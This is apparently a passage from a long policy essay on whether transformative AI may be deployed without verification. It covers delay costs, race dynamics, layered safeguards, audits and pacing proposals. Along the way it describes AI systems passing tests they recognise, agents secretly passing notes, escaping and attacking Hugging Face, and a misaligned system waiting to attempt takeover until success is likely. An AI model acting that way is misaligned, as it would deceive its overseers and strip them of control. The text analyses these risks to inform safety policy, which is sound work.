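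In Gan's main plan, the company first puts all its computing power into safety and then does the development it postponed. Computing power quadruples every year in the model, so work that would have taken half of the company's chips takes only an eighth of them a year later. The remaining chips can continue safety research. Even if that research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the main scenario at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have had from AI services over five years.

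Gan does not estimate how much harm a catastrophe would do, but the comparison at the start of this section implies a threshold. The plan lowers the risk by 67 percentage points and gives up 0.13 of the value of five years of AI services, so it is worthwhile if the harm from a catastrophe would exceed 0.13/0.67, or about a fifth, of that value. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control, which would surely be worse than that. Anyone who still prefers full speed has to dispute the 75% risk or doubt that safety research would lower it.

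Adequate evidence may also be unattainable. If catastrophes must be as rare as regulators require for aircraft, no feasible amount of testing can show that they are that rare (section 7). Requiring adequate evidence would then delay deployment as long as requiring proof would, and whether that is acceptable depends on what would be lost by waiting.

### What a year of delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that it costs a great deal. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The reasoning is roughly this:

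1. Disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day.
2. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could prevent most of these deaths.
3. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only while it lowers the risk of disaster fast enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime.

In the simplest version, people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence they would have 1,400, which is the average if everybody kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises the average when

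(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

That version compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay is usually between zero and nine years. The case for launching early is stronger when safety research is either very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting barely reduces it.

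Bostrom's figures also imply a limit on how long the second audit should take. The model assumes a constant death rate, so with 40 years left on average, 1 person in 40 dies each year. At that rate, cutting the risk from 2.3% to 0.5% justifies a wait of about nine months. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 1 person in 130. The constant rate overstates the deaths during a short delay about threefold, because most people alive today will die decades from now. At the actual death rate, the same fall in risk justifies a wait of about two and a half years.

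Delay also does less harm if cures would arrive slowly anyway. New drugs have to go through clinical trials that take years. If trials are what holds a drug up, releasing the model that designs it six months late may delay the drug by less than six months. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss this obstacle and say they want to make trials faster, which might save more lives than releasing the model early.

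*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues against slowing down because a short pause could become permanent, which would do much more harm. On this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and "a pause probably equals an AI winter". Cheaper chips drive progress in the long run, but in the short run progress depends on investors, who are easily frightened and hard to win back. This is a reason to worry about a long halt across the industry, but a weak reason to rush one release, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September and released its successor in November.

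Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has written about the risks of AI, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's calculation ignores future generations and mostly ignores what people want apart from their own wellbeing. Most people would not accept a 95% chance of dying in 2030, or even a 1% chance, in exchange for living to 1,000. Häggström thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a step, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

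Bostrom is open about considering only people who are alive now. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that this was only one part of a more plausible view, and not the position he would endorse all things considered. The 97% is the level of risk at which superintelligence stops raising average life expectancy under certain assumptions, so it is not by itself a reason to accept a risk anywhere near that high.

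Someone can also take the harm of delay seriously and still want to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, yet he wants companies to improve their models more slowly.

### If one company waits, another may not

Companies and governments often defend an early deployment by pointing to their rivals:

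1. If careful developers wait, less careful ones or rival states will deploy similar systems anyway.
2. Waiting therefore does not make the world safer.
3. It does give up the benefits and the lead.

In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown. Two days later Trump rejected it, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Sacks had warned in June that too much regulation could cost the United States its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Amodei shares part of this view. He thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

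Waiting can still reduce the risk even if rivals really will deploy anyway. Suppose a rival is certain to deploy a model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If the company in the example also deploys now, the chance of at least one disaster is 7.2%. If the company waits for the second audit, the chance is 5.5%, so waiting still removes nearly all of the 1.8 points.

The argument is stronger if the company's decision changes what the rival does. Suppose the rival would deploy only if the company waited. Waiting would backfire if it gave the rival more than a 36% chance of deploying, because 36% of 5% is 1.8%. Deploying early could also help defend against the rival's model, and Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI. That is a good reason to give people who repair software early access to a model, though the company could do this without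 releasing it to everyone else.

A country with a six-month lead also has time for a two-month audit, and it can use more of its lead if its rivals slow down too. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes how one company could try to get its rivals to slow down. It would stop its research into new capabilities, move the researchers to alignment and product work, and resume if its pause did not lead others to pause. This limits what the company can lose. But Irving acknowledges that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether the pause was working, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

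The AI Futures Project proposes something similar for the United States. It wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to reach a deal with China (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If China were determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Every company in the race can think of itself as the careful one. If they all accept the argument about rivals, they will all deploy early, even if each would prefer that everyone waited. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. Karpf also doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

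### Learning from systems that are already in use

Some supporters of deployment think that it makes later systems safer:

1. Researchers learn how AI goes wrong mainly by working with real systems.
2. Systems short of superintelligence can go wrong without doing irreparable harm.
3. Several imperfect safeguards together can keep their failures rare.

Amodei wants to slow down, but he gives good evidence that researchers learn a lot from real systems. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying the risks then to trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that studying them for one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

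Researchers can study a model before the public has it, so the value of studying a real system is a reason to build one but not to release it at once. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks or months after an advanced system exists, when researchers can examine it in a restricted setting. Under many assumptions, the best plan is therefore to build the system quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

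Releasing a model gives researchers experience of situations that nobody thought to stage. The attack on Hugging Face taught them a great deal, hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But the failures they learn from become more damaging as models improve. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents with greater abilities could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

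Nanda is more optimistic about combining safeguards, at least for systems that are transformative but not superintelligent. He thinks they will probably be far easier to evaluate and control. Suppose safety training prevents 80% of dangerous actions, a probe and a monitor of written reasoning each catch 70% of the rest, and a sealed container stops 90% of whatever is left. If the safeguards fail independently, the share that gets through is

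0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.18%

If the model learns to evade the training, the probe and the monitor together, only the container remains and 10% gets through. This is why Nanda wants safeguards that fail in different ways (section 4).

A company that learns from its systems also has to change its plans as evidence comes in. Bostrom models this with a system whose risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. A system with risk r fails each safety test with probability r. Passing one test lowers the average risk to about 20%, before counting any improvement in the system. The best policy is to launch soon after repeated passes and wait after failures, so the best launch date depends on the test results. The model's weak point is its assumption that dangerous systems fail tests in proportion to their danger, since a system that recognises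 the tests may pass them all.

The policy also requires someone who can wait. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) defines *capability restraint* as the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it, and distinguishes it from making systems safer and from judging how risky they are. A company can learn from use that its model is dangerous and still be unable to stop because it has promised the model to customers or fears a rival.

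### Nanda's three options for superintelligence

Nanda does not expect combined safeguards to be highly reliable against superintelligence. In May 2025 he saw three options:

- do not build it;
- rely on earlier AI systems to find better safety methods;
- deploy it without fully reliable safeguards, after doing as much as possible to improve the odds.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, uses "handoverism" to mean letting AI systems take charge. He supports not building superintelligence, and apart from that he knows of no plan as promising as handoverism.

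Relying on earlier AI systems is attractive because they could do far more research than people can. Nanda suggested in the interview that an early system might help developers become more confident in the next one if they can be confident that it is not sabotaging them, though he added that it might not. The process would have to work many times. If each of ten generations has a 98% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, the chance that all ten do is 82%. Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI in safety research nebulous, and does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

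People who would deploy without full reliability disagree about how far the risks can be reduced. Amodei believes that with the right choices they can be "very small", though never zero. Lifland replies that getting them that low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

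The case for learning from use therefore applies only to systems short of superintelligence, and somebody has to recognise when a system is about to reach it. Amodei reports that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026, so developers may have little time to apply what they learn from one generation of systems before the next arrives.

### Reducing the loss

Kapoor and colleagues put less weight on certainty about any one model. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so society needs defences that work even when some model is unsafe or in the wrong hands. Aligning models is only one of these defences. They want to make the most neglected one, *resilience*, central. Resilience is the ability of institutions and infrastructure to withstand and recover from failures.

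Resilience lowers the loss from a disaster. Suppose that backup systems, faster software repairs and better monitoring for new diseases cut that loss from 1,000 units to 50. The company in the example should then deploy with a 2.3% risk, even though nobody has learned anything new about its model.

This view develops one that Narayanan and Kapoor set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and objected to treating AI as a separate species. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI is transformative, but expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly than its capabilities improve, limiting how fast society changes. They criticise both people who treat slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe and people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake,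 for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

The case for deploying without verification still requires evidence, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure both the benefits and the harms of AI. It also depends on society becoming resilient in time. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of critical infrastructure in the United States, and that companies are adopting it faster than anyone can guard against the risks. An electricity company that depends on a model has more to lose when the model fails, so it can cite resilience as a reason to deploy one only if it can already supply power with the model switched off.

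## The case against deploying transformative AI without verification

Someone can accept that delay costs lives and still oppose deploying transformative AI now. The argument runs like this:

1. Some failures of such a system would be permanent.
2. Evidence from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones.
3. Whoever imposes a risk on everyone owes the evidence that it is small enough.
4. Neither explanations nor tests supply that evidence today.
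5. Nobody should therefore deploy such a system yet.

These premises can be true even if AI will probably turn out well. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the best-known book on this side, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the much stronger claim that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. A reviewer for Lawfare considers this unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. These questions are a good reason to doubt a confident prediction of doom, but they also make it hard to be confident of safety, which is all the argument above requires.

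### Mistakes that nobody can take back

People have made most technologies safe by learning from accidents. Boeing, for example, fixed the 737 MAX after two crashes. This works only if enough people survive the first failure and can still make changes. A severe enough engineered epidemic could kill too many people, and an AI system that had escaped human control could prevent people from making changes.

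When a failure could be permanent, wrongly releasing a dangerous system is much worse than wrongly holding back a safe one, which the company can still release next year. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little.

The best objection is that a halt might be permanent too. Investors might never return, as wolajacy fears, or the powers needed to enforce a worldwide ban might lead to a lasting tyranny. Grace compares the first worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. If the technology is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget it.

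It is possible to compare the two risks. Let V be the value of what successful AI would add to the world, and W the value of what a disaster would destroy. Suppose a halt lowers the chance of disaster by r but has a chance q of never ending. Leaving aside the cost of the delay itself, the halt is worthwhile if

r × (V + W) > q × V

This is always true when r is at least q, because a disaster destroys W as well as preventing V. If V and W are equal, r only has to exceed half of q. A halt with a 5% chance of becoming permanent would then have to lower the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points. A two-month audit has almost no chance of becoming permanent, so this objection applies mainly to long, worldwide bans.

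The first premise also limits the argument. Many AI systems cannot do permanent harm even if they fail badly, and the conclusion does not apply to them.

### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods, Before and After a system becomes powerful enough to kill its developers. Developers have to align the system Before, and the alignment must still hold After, in conditions they could never test. Their book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs.

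Suppose misaligned AI systems attempt a takeover only when their chance of success is at least 50%. The chance of success is 1% for the first generation, 5% for the second, 20% for the third and 60% for the fourth. The first three generations behave well, so each has a clean safety record. The fourth makes the first attempt, which will probably succeed.

A less patient system that acts on a 10% chance of success would make its attempt in the third generation. It would fail four times out of five, and people would then have a warning. *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which quotes the Before and After passage, accepts that a weaker system might gamble because it expects more powerful ones to follow. The essay maintains that a system that could take over with 95% confidence would still put developers in a significantly new situation.

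*Contra Collier on IABIED* is a reply to Clara Collier's review of the book in *Asterisk Magazine*. Collier thinks the book does not adequately address a fairly strong argument that people might be fine because progress will be gradual. If each generation is only slightly stronger than the last, developers may get several chances to notice and correct a problem. In the example, gradual progress helps with the impatient system but not the patient one, so the disagreement is partly about how patient a misaligned system would be, which nobody knows.

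*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, from the AI start-up Mechanize, raises a different objection, which its title suggests is that the theory of doom can't be falsified. If good behaviour in weaker systems never counts as evidence of safety, it is hard to see what could count against the theory before it is too late. This is a fair objection to a prediction of certain doom, but the second premise claims only that evidence *may* not carry over. Developers could partly test that by writing down, before training each new model, how it should behave if the lessons from the previous one still apply, and then checking.

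There are too few generations for this to show much. If five such predictions in a row came true, the method could still have a failure rate of up to 45%, at the 95% confidence level used in section 6. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 generations. Developers would need some understanding of *why* the lessons carry over, which interpretability might one day provide.

### Who owes the evidence

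The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. If nobody can tell whether a model's risk is 0.1% or 10%, the side that bears the burden of proof will lose.

Societies do not halt most new technologies, so some opponents of a moratorium think its supporters bear the burden of proof. But most new technologies can do only limited damage, which people can observe and repair. Societies often set stricter safety standards for the exceptions. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's existing risk of dying in an accident, an increase of about 1 in 2 million a year.

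In section 6, a clean audit left a 2.3% chance of a hidden objective. If a hidden objective always led to everyone's death, that chance would be about 46,000 times the yearly risk the Commission accepts for people living near a reactor, and the expected number of deaths would be about 190 million.

Withholding a cure puts the sick at risk, as a company can point out, so the harm from delay belongs in the calculation. But deploying an unverified model could cause a disaster that affects everyone, and nobody can opt out of that risk the way a patient can refuse an experimental drug. The company also has the model, the data and the staff, so it can produce evidence about safety more easily than anyone else.

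Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, addresses company leaders who admit that their work has a sizable chance of destroying humanity but say that they cannot stop the race and can at least run it more safely. He is unsure what is right in that position, but he is confident that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances. On this view, a company that relies on the race argument from section 9 takes on this further duty, even if the argument also excuses its decision to build.

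### Which critics require proof

People who oppose deployment on these grounds would accept different kinds of evidence:

| Position | What they oppose | What would satisfy them | Is that a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Anyone building superintelligence with current methods | Far better understanding of such systems | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and public support | No |
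| Roman Yampolskiy | Building AI that nobody has shown people can control | A demonstration that control is possible | Close to it |

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a worldwide halt. They object that developers grow AI systems without understanding them, so a mature engineering science could in principle resolve their objection without a formal proof.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories, in October 2025, also included the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures, according to its website. Scientists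 can reach a consensus without a proof, as they did on the safety of vaccines through large trials, but nobody can run a trial of whether superintelligence kills everyone. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how many must agree.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that researchers should show that the control problem is solvable before they try to build a controlled superintelligence. He also doubts that anyone can fully verify such a system, partly because a proof is only as reliable as the verifier that checked it, and each verifier needs another to check it. This series never ends, so people can become more confident but never certain.

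The regress applies to every proof, including the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 (section 5), but people can stop checking once the remaining doubt is small. If three independent checkers each miss an error 1% of the time, all three will miss it one time in a million. A harder problem for superintelligence is that nobody knows what statement the checkers should verify (section 3). If Yampolskiy is right that control is impossible, requiring a demonstration of control amounts to a permanent ban, while the other two positions would allow a ban to be revised.

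### Does today's evidence fall short?

The fourth premise is the best supported. Sections 4 to 6 showed why explanations and tests leave a risk that nobody can measure well. Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, writing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.

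Companies released every earlier model without such a case and no catastrophe followed, but most of those models were too weak to cause one, and tests could show this fairly well. As models improve, this evidence stops being available. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in capability (section 1).

Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the risk. He is right, but even careful developers need a way to measure whether their choices were careful enough. The fourth premise is about the lack of such a measurement.

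### Slowing down instead of stopping

In January 2026, Amodei described even a substantial slowdown in AI development as untenable. By September he had changed his mind, because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that companies first admit outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, which would require a narrow antitrust waiver. Finally, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

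He would use an extra year or two for four kinds of work. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, lists them:

- **operational excellence**, which includes monitoring, sealed test environments and cleaner training data;
- **alignment**, or training models to behave well;
- **interpretability**;
- **testing**, with a wider range of evaluations, because more capable models are better at hiding problems.

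The first needs no scientific breakthrough, and it could have helped at OpenAI, where a monitor that might have caught the attack was not running. The other three could provide some of the missing evidence, but nobody knows whether two years would be enough.

Amodei thought a pause in 2023 was pointless because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much (section 9). His reasoning applies the second premise to the past. If lessons from the models of 2023 would not have carried over to those of 2026, lessons from 2026 may not carry over to superintelligence either. Amodei can reply that the behaviour he worries about now exists, so researchers can examine it. That reply is good for deception and cyberattacks but weaker for a system that could take over the world, because nobody has one to examine.

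Amodei's actual measures would buy much less than a year. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period (section 8) is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended for the industry, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. Lifland estimated how much time such measures would gain if companies kept to them throughout. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, made a similar estimate for a limit on computing power:

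| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait | 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| At most 15% of computing power for improving capabilities, from January 2027 | About a year |

These figures come from rough models with wide uncertainty. Still, only the last measure reaches the lower end of what Amodei says he could use.

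*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow down to 85. Even if there are six more generations before humans lose control, a 14-day wait for each adds up to only 84 days. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its rivals do. The comparison is persuasive if the edge is close and nobody can see it. Someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that careful engineering can keep the risk low would not accept that the car is heading for a cliff.

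### Who should set the pace

Even a well-chosen speed limit works only if it binds the company. Karpf objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires bank supervisors and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf thinks the arrangement looks more like Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's false accounts.

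In his November essay, Amodei answers part of this by asking Congress to require testing and embedded evaluators, but he does not answer Karpf's complaint that an industry should not design its own regulation. Amodei concedes a related point about Anthropic's long safety reports, in a sentence that Brittney Ball quotes: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published a shorter and angrier objection. The statement, reproduced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed it within a week, including Nobel and Turing Award winners. The signatories do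 not all want the same thing; *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one was Beff Jezos, a leading figure in a movement that wants AI to advance faster.

The statement shows that people with opposing views distrust Anthropic's claim to be the careful company. That distrust is not evidence that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than its rivals' models, and a company can be inconsistent and still be right about the risk. But the distrust matters because, without verification, people have to rely on the company's own judgement.

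In July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has yet worked out what pacing means or how to enforce it, so lawmakers in a hurry may adopt a flawed version.

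### Danger before release

A rule against *releasing* unverified AI could fail to prevent the failure it was meant for, because companies use their most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, as saying that such models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan also doubts that the tests companies publish before a release represent how they have actually used the model. OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to one another for months before the attack on Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

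Suppose a company's internal agents carry out a million tasks a day, and each task has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a serious escape. Over 90 days of internal use, the chance of at least one escape is 59%. An audit on day 90 would come too late to reduce that risk. If the company audits the model before internal use and cuts the risk per task by 90%, the chance falls to about 9%.

Westover makes the same point by imagining a magic box that can tell whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. A company that used the box only to block harmful deployments would still be making a mistake, because thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the methods for making one, and deploy it themselves. Internal use also helps to build the next model, so by the time an auditor rejects one model, the company may have used it to train a stronger one. METR found in November that Anthropic's models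 were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times.

The Statement on Superintelligence avoids this gap by covering development, and Amodei's proposed law would let the government block training and internal use. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. A complete ban on internal use would go too far, because researchers need access to a model to study it. Anthropic's 14-day rule is meant to allow such study by barring only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. The rule will be hard to enforce, since a model that repairs the company's software also speeds up its researchers' work.

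### Meeting the standard in stages

For Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, the problem is having enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. This suggests a standard that rises with the harm a system could do:

| What the system could do if it tried | Evidence that would be enough | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| No permanent harm | Outside experts with full access cannot get dangerous abilities out of it | For weaker models |
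| Permanent harm, but only by getting past its controls | Proofs about the container, and a measured detection rate for planted sabotage | In part |
| Permanent harm whatever the controls | A tested method for predicting what the system will choose to do | No |

To meet the standard, a company would have to agree on the numbers before the test and let outsiders do the measuring. In the second row, for example, outsiders might plant 1,000 acts of sabotage. If the company's monitor catches them all, it misses at most 0.3% of sabotage of that kind. The company could then use the model inside the container for work where that miss rate is acceptable, without proving anything about the model itself. Even Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic's standards, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

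Someone has to notice when a system is about to move from the second row to the third. Westover compares waiting until then to braking at the edge of a cliff with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks. If assessors could be wrong by six months about when a model will be able to defeat its controls, the company has to stop at least six months before the date they predict. It would then be stopping a model that still passes every test, with customers waiting and rivals close behind.

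Westover expects auditors to give in to that pressure, because safety cases rest on judgement, which people can always dispute. Companies would carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". As a stopgap, Westover suggests cruder rules that are easier to check, such as a ban on using models less than six months old to do AI research.

Larsen and Dean's limit on computing power has the same advantage. In their example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to improving capabilities and 4% to other research, such as safety. An independent auditor could confirm figures like these and later check that the share for capabilities had fallen below 15%. This would verify that the company had slowed down, which is much easier than verifying that its model is safe. Larsen and Dean think the year gained would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments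 to use it to negotiate a more lasting agreement.
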